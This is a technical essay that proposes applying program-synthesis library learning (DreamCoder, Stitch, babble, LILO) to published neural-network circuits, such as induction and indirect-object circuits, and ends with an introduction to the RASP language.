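# Learning a shared vocabulary of computational primitives from neural circuits

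## Neural circuits and the proposal to find their common parts

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody writes the algorithm it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these algorithms from trained networks. Much of their work describes circuits, which are parts of a network's computation graph that are causally responsible for a given behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that has already appeared in a text. They have described many circuits, mostly one at a time and each in its own terms.

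Program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, has a technique called library learning for a problem that looks similar. Given a set of programs, library learning finds functions that make the set shorter overall when the programs call them instead of repeating their code. DreamCoder, by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), and the later system Stitch both do this. The proposal is to treat circuits as the programs, in the hope that a small set of named operations, called primitives, would be enough to rebuild the circuits already known.

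### How a transformer computes

Nearly all the circuits at issue come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector and overwrites nothing. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

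$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f$ from its MLP block. The running total is the residual stream. Because it only accumulates, a late layer can read what a much earlier one wrote. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide each head's work into choosing where to read and choosing what to copy. To choose where to read, the head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position so far, and reads most from the positions where the two match best. A separate set of learned weights determines which part of the source vector to add to the current one. An MLP block works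 on each position separately. It passes the vector through a layer of simple units, called neurons, and adds the result back. Rai and colleagues attribute most of the recall of stored facts and much of the arithmetic to these blocks.

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. A single neuron may respond both to French text and to Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features (properties of the input that its activations record) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. Interference between features stays tolerable because few are active at once. To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People find these features easier to interpret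 than neurons, but the reconstruction is imperfect, and Rai and colleagues report doubts about whether the model uses every feature an autoencoder finds.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers look for a circuit by first drawing the model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges show which components' outputs feed into which others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The circuit is the subgraph that still produces the behaviour being studied when everything outside it is switched off.

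Switching off a component is called ablation. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components use the average output as a constant. Instead, they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. Their task involved a repeated name, so they averaged over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removed the repetition but kept the grammar.

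Patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much the output changes. For example, GPT-2 small continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The contrasting prompt gives a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end years. If replacing a component's activation with its value from that prompt weakens the model's preference for numbers above 17, the component matters for this task.

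Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time, and permanently deletes any edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. On the war-dates task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. After such a search, researchers test the remaining circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full network does.

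### Two circuits

The standard small example of a circuit is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the circuit leads the model to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They found it in a two-layer toy model, where it requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. At B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer reads from the position just before, which holds A. It adds to B's vector the information "A came before this".
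2. At the second A, the induction head in the later layer forms a query from the current token. The key at B's position carries the information from step 1, so query and key match there.
3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position, B, into the vector at the second A. The logit for B rises.

The match lands on B rather than the earlier A because of what step 1 wrote. Ablating the previous-token head leaves the induction head with nothing to match against. The circuit works whatever tokens A and B are, so the same two heads will complete "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D" with the word fragment "urs". The circuit's operations are a shift by one place, a match and a copy.

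The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is much messier. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model ranks "Mary" above "John", and it gets such sentences right 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discount the repeated one and output the other. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", read from the first "John" and record the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they read less from either "John". The name movers read from "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes previous-token and induction heads, which here flag "John" as a repeat rather than predict what follows it. Backup name movers copy the name only when researchers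 ablate the regular ones. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. The account leaves out the MLP blocks, although ablating all of them after the first destroys the behaviour.

### The catalogue as it stands

Library learning would have to work on a catalogue of the published circuits and those that software now collects. Six entries from a table by Rai and colleagues illustrate what this catalogue contains.

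| Behaviour | Model | What the circuit consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 small | 2 heads |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 26 heads |
| Later year in a date range | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks |
| Gendered pronoun after a profession | GPT-2 small | 21 heads and MLP blocks |
| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | Fewer than 100 autoencoder features |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Llama 3 8B | 6, 6, 20 and 6 heads, plus every MLP block |

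Few entries like these have been made by hand, but automation is quickly adding others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites circuits that Anthropic researchers extracted from Claude 3.5, each for a single prompt, covering poem planning, medical diagnosis and the refusal of unsafe requests. Producing many circuits is no longer difficult. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes 1,000 such circuits that researchers generated from Wikipedia snippets and had a language model label and rate. The researchers read the ten highest-rated circuits themselves and judged two interesting.

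The entries are hard to compare, most obviously because they use different units. A head, an MLP block and an autoencoder feature differ in size, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) splits each head into four nodes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that neither neurons nor heads are natural units, since both respond to unrelated things. The choice of unit can also change the account of a circuit. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire retraced the date-range behaviour with learned features in place of the MLP blocks, and saw differences from the original account of heads and MLP blocks. Even induction looks more complicated when the units are smaller. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning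 Tasks* (2026), a search inside a five-layer model trained on a two-step version of the task kept seven units, of which four belonged to the textbook mechanism and three were helpers that a search over whole heads would have missed.

The choice of method matters about as much. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose algorithm was known in advance. It did poorly when they patched in activations from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when they patched in zeros. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *CircuitKIT* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery algorithms, and that most papers hard-code their own choice. They also explain that the same few tasks keep turning up because many algorithms need matched pairs of prompts, which are laborious to write for new tasks.

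CircuitKIT stores the results of thirteen discovery algorithms in one file format. Each file holds the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings, the level of detail and a score for every component. This solves the record-keeping part of the problem. But library learning requires information about what a head does, and a score shows only that the head matters for a task.

### What the proposal asks for

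The input is a set of circuit descriptions $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each written as a program in one base language, the stock of operations available at the start. The output has two parts. One is a library $L$ of typed operations, where "typed" means that each declares what kind of thing it takes in and gives back, such as a token or a position in the text. The other is a rewritten version $R_i$ of every circuit that calls those operations and still computes what $C_i$ computed. Among all the libraries that allow this, the method looks for the one that makes

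$$|L| + |R_1| + \dots + |R_n|$$

smallest, where the bars stand for description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down. An operation earns its place only if the circuits save more by calling it than the library spends on defining it.

There is some reason to expect that neural circuits share parts. The last step of the induction circuit copies a token from a chosen position to the current one, and the name movers in the indirect-object circuit do the same. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit for syllogisms ("All A are B, all B are C") with phases called duplication, suppression and mover, which resembles the indirect-object circuit. The two may share a mechanism, or the later researchers may have adopted the earlier vocabulary, and prose descriptions aren't enough to tell which.

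The most practical of the hoped-for gains is that finding circuits would take less work. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) suggests storing representative circuits and starting from those when using circuits to correct facts inside a model, because finding a new circuit for every fact may take too much work to be worthwhile. A library would go further by storing operations that might fit a model nobody has examined yet. This works only to the extent that new circuits contain known parts, and researchers still dispute the universality hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on similar circuits.

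The most clearly needed benefit of a shared library is a way to compare circuits. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, complain that circuits often remain "isolated experimental artefacts", with no agreed way to tell when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise want local findings to add up to cumulative knowledge. With a shared library, researchers could judge how similar two circuits are by how closely their programs match in the operations they call and how those operations are arranged.

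A shared vocabulary could also help researchers predict a network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour from its mechanism, even on arbitrary inputs. Knowing a primitive's weak points would make this easier. For example, match-and-copy has no single right answer when A has occurred twice with different successors, so any circuit that depends on it ought to be unreliable on such text. This gain seems the least certain, because the rewritten program must be faithful on inputs that nobody used to find the circuit.

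### What counts as a primitive

A primitive is a named operation, with inputs and outputs, that can appear in the descriptions of several circuits. Other writers use the word differently. The opening post of the forum thread *What is a circuit?* suggested taking features as the primitives and circuits as sequences of operations on them. But a feature, such as "this text is French", is a piece of information that a primitive would operate on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) applies "computational primitive" to circuits themselves. A whole circuit is specific to one behaviour in one network, and it would count as a primitive only if other circuits used it as a step, as the indirect-object circuit arguably does with induction.

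Wiring patterns are easier to confuse with primitives. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and co-workers called patterns that recur across circuits "motifs". In both circuits above, one head writes information that a later head uses to choose where to read. The wiring is much the same, but in induction this information marks the position to read from, and in the indirect-object circuit it marks positions to avoid. A library that stored only the wiring would merge the two.

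### Nearest relatives

A literature search in December 2026 found no published system that runs library learning over a catalogue of circuits. Several projects do part of this. *Program synthesis via mechanistic interpretability* (2024) presents a method for turning trained networks into ordinary code. This would supply the input for library learning, but the method does not look for functions that the programs share. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) builds a library of executable circuits covering fourteen tasks. Its circuit for deciding whether two points in a network are within six links of each other calls two circuits learned earlier, one for up to two links and one for up to four. However, the training procedure was designed to produce reusable parts, and networks like GPT-2 were not trained that way.

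In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) take circuits from ordinary language models and cluster each circuit's features by the contexts in which they are active. They then look for features that repeatedly fall in the same cluster across circuits. On circuits that continue number sequences, this produced one group that detects opening brackets and another of induction features. To test the clusters, they had a language model caption half of each cluster's features, then pick out one of the remaining features from among features outside the cluster. With circuits of 200 features, the captioning model succeeded 64% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 74% for GPT-2 small. These clusters have no inputs or outputs, so a circuit cannot be written as a program that calls them.

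Aljaafari and colleagues come closest. They use inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to derive a signature for each circuit from its structure, and they pair it with a summary of what the circuit's components do. Signatures can be compared by formally testing whether one rule is a more general version of another, and they carry over to some extent between model sizes and architecture families. A signature can be used to recognise a mechanism, but library learning would have to supply the operations for rebuilding it.

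## How library learning finds reusable functions in a set of programs

Library learning comes from a practical problem in program synthesis. A synthesiser searches for a program that fits a task, usually given as a few example inputs and their correct outputs. Ellis and colleagues point out that the difficulty of this search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. A library reduces depth, since one call to a "largest element" function replaces all the code that finds the largest element. But each function added to the library also increases breadth a little, so functions that hardly any program needs slow the search.

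### DreamCoder

DreamCoder builds its library while it solves tasks. It starts with a base language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, then cycles through three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks with its current library. A neural network takes a task's examples and predicts which functions the solution is likely to contain. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of predicted probability and keeps up to five that work. In the first sleep phase, abstraction, it searches these programs for shared code and adds that code to the library as new functions. In the other sleep phase, dreaming, it retrains the network. Half the training examples are tasks DreamCoder has already solved. A couple of hundred real tasks would be too few to train on, so for the other half it samples random programs from the library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those.

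For circuits, the abstraction phase is the one that matters, because the catalogue would take the place of the programs found while awake. This phase looks for the library

$$L = \arg\max_{L}\; P[L] \prod_{x \in X} \;\max_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L].$$

Here $X$ is the set of tasks and $\rho_x$ is the program that solved task $x$. A refactoring of a program is a differently written program that computes the same thing. $P[L]$ is higher for shorter libraries. For a task with example inputs and outputs, the likelihood $P[x \mid \rho]$ is 1 if the program gets them right and 0 if it doesn't. $P[\rho \mid L]$ is the probability of getting the program by combining functions from $L$ at random, so it falls with every extra call. Because of the inner maximum, each task is scored using the refactoring of $\rho_x$ that is most probable under $L$.

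Taking negative logarithms turns this into a sum of lengths, because an efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on something with probability $p$. The best library is then the one that minimises

$$-\log P[L] \;+\; \sum_{x \in X}\; \min_{\rho}\big(-\log P[x \mid \rho] - \log P[\rho \mid L]\big).$$

The likelihood term is zero for a program that solves its task and infinite for one that fails, so being short cannot make up for a wrong answer. When every program solves its task, only the length of the library and the lengths of the rewritten programs remain, which give the sum $|L| + |R_1| + \dots + |R_n|$ from the previous section.

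These libraries can be several layers deep. On lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest element, and used that to find the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the base language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years. On text-editing problems, the share DreamCoder solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7% before learning to 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started from arithmetic and general list functions and found 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It wrote a general inverse-square function and used it for both gravity and the force between electric charges. The circuit proposal is meant to produce very similar results, in which one operation appears inside two descriptions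 that nobody had connected.

The full DreamCoder system solved more unseen tasks in every domain than a version that stored whole solutions in its library without looking for shared parts. The current catalogue of circuits is like that version's library, because it lists complete circuits, each under its own name.

### Why programs need rewriting first

Two programs can share a function without having any suitable piece of code in common. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The base language has no `map`, the standard function that applies another function to each element of a list, so both programs spell out the recursion. They handle the first element, then do the same to the rest of the list.

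The programs differ only in the middle, where one has `x + x` and the other has `x - 1`. A caller can't supply either expression as an argument, because `x` is the current element and exists only inside the recursion. DreamCoder therefore rewrites `x + x` as "the function that adds its input to itself, applied to `x`", and `x - 1` as "the function that subtracts one from its input, applied to `x`". The caller can then supply the function as an argument, and the rest of the code, which is the same in both programs, is `map`.

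The rewriting makes both programs longer at first, and there is no way to tell from either program that it will help later, so DreamCoder has to consider a great many rewritings. This small example has about $10^{14}$ refactorings, even with a limit on the number of evaluation steps between a program and its refactoring. Ellis and colleagues designed a data structure that stores shared parts only once, which fits all the refactorings into about a million nodes. DreamCoder can build it in minutes, whereas listing the refactorings one at a time would take centuries.

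Library learning still takes a lot of computation. Given only a minimal set of operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, DreamCoder reconstructed `map` and most of the other standard list functions, but this took five days on 64 processors.

### Stitch on three small programs

Stitch, the algorithm in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023), avoids most of this work by not refactoring. It builds the new function directly, one symbol at a time, and at each step checks how much of the existing code the function would still fit. The paper explains the algorithm using three short programs. The notation puts the operator first, so `(+ 3 (* a b))` means $3 + a \times b$, and `λx.` introduces an input called `x`.

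| Original program | Rewritten with `fn0` |
|---|---|
| `λx. (+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))` | `λx. (fn0 (+ 2 4) 2)` |
| `λxs. (map (λx. (+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))) xs)` | `λxs. (map (λx. (fn0 4 (+ 3 x))) xs)` |
| `λx. (* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1))))` | `λx. (* 2 (fn0 x (+ 2 1)))` |

The search begins with a single hole, written `??`, which stands for code that Stitch has yet to fill in. Stitch expands a hole by replacing it with an operator, a number or an argument. For example, it can expand `??` to `(+ ?? ??)`, then to `(+ 3 ??)`, then to `(+ 3 (* ?? ??))` and finally to `(+ 3 (* a b))`. An expression that still has holes is a partial abstraction. `(+ 3 (* a b))` has no holes left, so programs can call it as a function, here named `fn0`, with arguments `a` and `b`.

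At each stage, Stitch keeps a list of match locations, the places in the programs that the expression fits. `(+ 3 ??)` fits four places, one each in the first and third programs and two in the second, where `(+ 3 x)` sits inside a larger match. Expanding the hole to `(* ?? ??)` rules out `(+ 3 x)` and leaves three. Filling in a hole never adds matches. The whole method depends on this fact, which lets Stitch avoid searching the programs again and gives an upper limit on what any branch of the search can achieve.

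A function can save at most the entire piece of code at each location it matches. The total size of the matching pieces is therefore an upper limit on the saving from any function that Stitch could reach by filling in the remaining holes. For `(+ 3 ??)`, the matching pieces contain 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols, so the limit is 24. If Stitch has already found a complete function that saves more than a branch's limit, it drops the branch and everything below it. It immediately drops an expression such as `(+ 5 ??)`, which matches nothing. Since Stitch only drops branches that can't contain a better function, it still finds the best single function, apart from a small exception for arguments that never vary, which made no difference on any of the experimental datasets.

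This pruning makes the search feasible. On eight larger sets of programs, Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch examined between 12 and 208 times as many candidates without the upper bound. With all its shortcuts turned off, it didn't finish on any of the eight within 90 minutes and 50 gigabytes of memory.

Stitch then rewrites the programs to call the new function. If two matches overlap and it can use only one, it works up from the smallest pieces of code to find the combination that saves the most. The new function joins the language as an ordinary symbol, and the search starts again on the shortened programs. Functions from later rounds can call earlier ones, so repeated rounds build a hierarchy. On technical drawings of nuts and bolts, Stitch built up from lines and arcs to larger and larger parts of the drawings. Stitch guarantees the best function only within each round, so the functions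 from several rounds may not form the best library.

If we count each operator, number and variable as one symbol and leave out the `λ` parts, `fn0` shortens the three programs in the small example from 25 symbols to 19. Its definition adds 5, for a total of 24 and a net saving of one symbol. Bowers and colleagues call this function, `(+ 3 (* a b))`, the best abstraction here, and it does give the shortest programs. The simpler function `(+ 3 a)` has four uses and its definition takes 3 symbols, which also gives a total of 24, so with only three programs, two quite different functions can tie.

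### How Stitch performs, and on what

Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs from DreamCoder's own experiments. Stitch found a function in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase, and used less than a hundredth of the memory. Stitch ran on one processor and DreamCoder on eight. In four of the five domains, Stitch's libraries always compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. They sometimes compressed less well on list problems, where functions like `map` are useful and Stitch has trouble finding them. A prototype that first performed a single round of DreamCoder's rewriting recovered `map` and four other such functions in under an hour, while DreamCoder needed about two and a half days to find all five.

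DreamCoder could not handle the larger sets of programs mentioned above. Each set contains 250 programs that draw objects or build block towers, and the average program length ranges from 76 to 189 symbols across the sets. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of the programs in each set, and Bowers and colleagues measured how much those functions shortened the other 20%. The unseen programs became 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter, nearly the same reduction as for the programs Stitch had learned from. This is good evidence that Stitch found real regularities in the data rather than accidents of the training programs. A library of circuit operations should also be tested on circuits that were not used to build it.

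However, these 250-program sets were designed to contain hierarchical structure, which is where those regularities came from. Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to DreamCoder's tasks in *AbstractBeam*: they include clusters of tasks that differ in a single number, such as "add 1" and "add 2", which makes shared functions easy to find. They added Stitch to a different synthesiser and tested it on list problems that were not designed to showcase library learning. It solved significantly more tasks than the same synthesiser without a library. So the method doesn't depend on planted repetition, but its best compression figures come from data with plenty of it. Neural networks aren't designed to have tidy shared parts, and researchers have described far fewer than 250 circuits by hand.

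### Matching programs that only look different

Stitch compares symbols, so it can miss functions that a person would see at once. For example, `(* 2 8)` and `(* 7 2)` both double a number, but Stitch can't detect this because the 2 is in a different place. *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a library learner called babble, which takes a list of equations along with the programs. With the equation $X + Y = Y + X$, babble can turn $1 + 3$ into $3 + 1$, compare it with $2 + 1$, and find the function $x + 1$.

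To find what two expressions share, babble uses anti-unification, an operation that computes the most specific pattern that fits both. Take two expressions that draw polygons, each by drawing one side, repeating it around a circle and scaling the result:

`scale(repRot(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)`

`scale(repRot(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)`

Anti-unification compares two expressions from the outside in. Both begin with `scale`, so `scale` goes into the pattern, and so do `repRot` and `side`. Where one expression has a 6 and the other an 8, it inserts a variable $X$ and records that $X$ stands for the pair (6, 8). The same pair appears twice more, and it uses $X$ each time. The last pair, (1, 2), is new, so it introduces $Y$. The result is `scale(repRot(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)`, a function that draws a regular polygon with any number of sides at any size. Because the pattern reuses $X$, changing the number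 of sides also changes the angle to match.

The hexagon in this example has a scale of 1, which does nothing. A programmer would usually leave it out, and then the two expressions would no longer begin with the same operation. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of leaving it out on three drawing programs, which total 208 symbols and compress to 72 with the polygon function. Removing the useless scaling shortened the originals to 196 symbols, but a method that only matches symbols could then compress them only to 81, because it learned a polygon function without a size and had to repeat the scaling elsewhere. Babble got back to 72 by using the equation "any figure equals itself scaled by 1", which let it treat the versions with and without the scaling as equivalent.

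With equations, each program has a huge number of equivalent versions, possibly infinitely many. babble stores them in an e-graph, a graph that groups equivalent expressions into classes and lets larger expressions refer to a class instead of a single member. babble runs anti-unification directly on pairs of classes to get candidate functions, then searches for the subset that minimizes the combined length of the library and programs. It can choose several functions at once, while Stitch chooses one at a time, but its search is approximate and can't guarantee the best result.

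babble compressed DreamCoder's benchmark programs better than DreamCoder did, and 10 to 100 times faster. Its own equations helped on all four sets of technical drawings. On drawings of gadgets, for example, compression improved from 5.3-fold to 7.1-fold. The drawback is that someone who knows the domain has to write the equations, between 7 and 17 of them for each set of drawings. For arithmetic and geometry this is easy enough. Nobody has written such a list for the operations inside a transformer.

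### Letting a language model write and name the functions

DreamCoder spends much of its time rediscovering things that any programmer knows. LILO (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for that part of the work. The model writes programs from plain-English task descriptions. LILO adds programs found by systematic search and passes the solutions to Stitch, which returns functions with names like `fn_42`. A step called AutoDoc then shows a language model examples of each function in use and has it write a name and a description. In one run, `fn_42` was a pattern that matched a, e, i, o or u, and AutoDoc named it `vowel_regex`.

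Grand and colleagues tested LILO on text editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing. The figures are the share of unseen tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with language guidance | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
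| LILO without search or names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| LILO without search | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Full LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

LILO scored highest in every domain, but the library added little on text editing and scenes, where a language model with search and no library came within a percentage point of LILO. On drawing, the library seems to have added eleven points, but even this gain is uncertain because the three LILO runs had a standard deviation of 22 points. The language model was Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, and current models may need a library less or use one better.

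A separate test gives clearer evidence that the libraries are useful. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran a systematic search with it, without a language model. The search solved 0.9% of drawing tasks with the base language, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's.

In the rows without search, giving the language model a library of unnamed functions made it worse at all three kinds of task than having no library. The functions were correct and made the programs shorter, but the model couldn't infer what they were for. Adding names recovered some of the loss on text editing and scenes but none on drawing, where several of AutoDoc's descriptions were wrong. One described a polygon function as doubling the length of each side, when the length was constant. A library can therefore compress programs very well and still be hard to use, and a fluent name doesn't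 show that the function has been understood. People reading a library of circuit operations could have the same problems.

### Work since 2025

More recent systems apply the method beyond small artificial languages. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) uses babble's combination of e-graphs and anti-unification to look for common patterns in jazz chord progressions. *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries for software verification, which must contain both shared functions and theorems about what they do. Two other systems have changed the score for reasons that are relevant to circuits.

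Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, work with ordinary Python. Their system, Librarian, has a language model propose many ways of rewriting a group of programs around a shared library, then picks the one with the best score. The score is description length, measured by how improbable the code is under a language model, so natural-looking code counts as short. They chose this over counting symbols because the shortest possible code tends to be unreadable. A rewritten program must also pass at least as many of its unit tests as the original did, or the score is infinitely bad. On competition programs, Librarian reduced description length by 47%, and the rewritten programs passed 90.7% of their tests, about six percentage points more than before. However, 38% of the functions in its libraries were used only once, so they weren't shared. A plain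 count of symbols would normally penalize such functions, because defining one adds more symbols than it removes.

GrowLibm, presented by Regehr, Briles and colleagues in *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), works on numerical code, where rounding can make a formula that is correct on paper give inaccurate results. It looks for expressions that would be worth having an expert implement, and ranks them by how much faster or more accurate the whole collection of programs would become. In a map-projection library it found $\log((1+x)/(1-x))$, which occurs in many projections, sometimes with the fraction upside down, and it identified the upside-down version as the same function applied to $-x$. Expert implementations of the functions it suggested raised the accuracy of one calculation from 56.0% to 93.5%.

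Ranking operations by usefulness seems to suit circuits better than ranking them only by how much they shorten descriptions, because an operation that makes many descriptions noticeably more faithful would be valuable even if it saved few symbols. Worked examples are needed to determine how badly a score based on length alone would rank operations for circuits.

All these systems learn from a fixed set of programs. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners who must form abstractions as they go, without knowing which tasks will come next. Interpretability researchers similarly don't know which circuits they will describe next. The functions that best shorten the current catalogue of circuits may not suit later ones, particularly since so many of the current circuits come from a few popular tasks.

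### What the programs must already be like

Library learning assumes that its programs are written in a formal language, that every expression has an exact meaning, and that someone can check whether each program is correct. The catalogue of circuits has no formal language and meets the other two assumptions only roughly.

Stitch and babble can only match programs written in a formal language. The catalogue holds English descriptions and component scores, so somebody would have to choose a base language and translate each circuit into it. Grand and colleagues explain that in ordinary program synthesis, leaving an important operation out of the base language can make tasks unsolvable, while including too many operations can make the search hopeless. With circuits, the designer might also build the primitives they expect to find into the base language.

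It is harder to give circuit components an exact meaning. Multiplication is the same operation in every program, so babble can rely on equations about it without exception. When two papers each report a "previous-token head", both heads probably attend mostly to the preceding position, but one may do so more sharply, or do something else on other kinds of text. Neither matching in Stitch nor anti-unification allows for near misses. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems whose solutions suit "crisp symbolic forms", and that most real data is messier. GrowLibm shows that library learning can tolerate inexact programs, but it measures their error against an exact formula. The error of a circuit description can be measured only against the full network's behavior on the inputs that someone runs.

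DreamCoder accepts only programs that solve their tasks, and Librarian relies on unit tests to check correctness. But circuits are faithful only to a degree, which depends on the ablation method. The objective can accommodate partial faithfulness. When DreamCoder learns probabilistic programs, $P[x \mid \rho]$ is the probability that the program produces the observed data, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A circuit program could be scored in the same way, by the probability it assigns to the network's actual behavior. An inaccurate program would then need extra bits to encode that behavior, and the search could weigh these against a shorter program description. The risk is that the search would favor simpler programs that ignore whatever the network does rarely.

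Programmers can also treat two programs as interchangeable if they always give the same output. DreamCoder does this when it keeps several solutions to a task and uses whichever compresses best. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) looks for a library in which every task has some solution, whether or not anyone has found it yet. This freedom helps compression greatly, but a circuit description is a claim about the steps a network takes, and a different program with the same output may describe those steps wrongly. For example, if one head copies a token from position A to position B and a later head copies it from B to C, an equation that merges the two copies into one preserves the output but deletes a head that patching shows to be real. Equations for circuits would therefore have to preserve the intermediate steps as well as the output, which rules out many of the rewrites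 that make babble and DreamCoder work so well.

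## Turning a circuit into a program that can be compressed

Stitch and babble take programs as input, but a published circuit is a graph. A label such as "layer 5, head 1" gives a node's place in the network but not the types of its input and output. Two circuits may use heads in different layers to do the same job, but a method that compares symbols will find nothing in common between those heads.

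Circuits also depend on the prompts used to find them. Many discovery methods subtract one prompt's activations from another's at each position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. By default, the CircuitKIT library from Seth and colleagues drops pairs that don't line up. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that copies lists. The token it needs next could be anywhere in the list, so the circuit connects the output to every position, and a list of another length needs another graph. A program needs only one instruction, which finds the right position and copies the token from it.

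### RASP, a language for transformer programs

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Every RASP variable holds one value per position in the input. A program starts with two variables, `tokens` and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others from them.

| Operation | What it computes | Part of a transformer |
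|---|---|---|
| `select` | For every pair of positions, whether a key and a query meet a condition | Where an attention head reads |
| `aggregate` | At each position, the average of a variable over the selected positions | What the head copies |
| Elementwise operations | A function of the values at one position | MLP block |
| `selector_width` | How many positions each position selected | A head followed by an MLP block |

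Two lines are enough to reverse a text:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", the first position selects index 2, which holds "y", so the output starts with "y". A program that counts letters is just as short. `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))` gives, for each position, the number of times its letter occurs in the input, which for "hello" is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

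RASP excludes operations that a transformer can't perform. For example, it has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. But it allows practically any elementwise operation, since a wide enough MLP block can approximate almost any function. A program could therefore look very short while doing most of its computation in one elementwise step, so a fair compression score would have to count the description of that function too.

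A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but not whether trained transformers solve it that way. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. The model reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had trained it to match those patterns as well as to produce the right answers.

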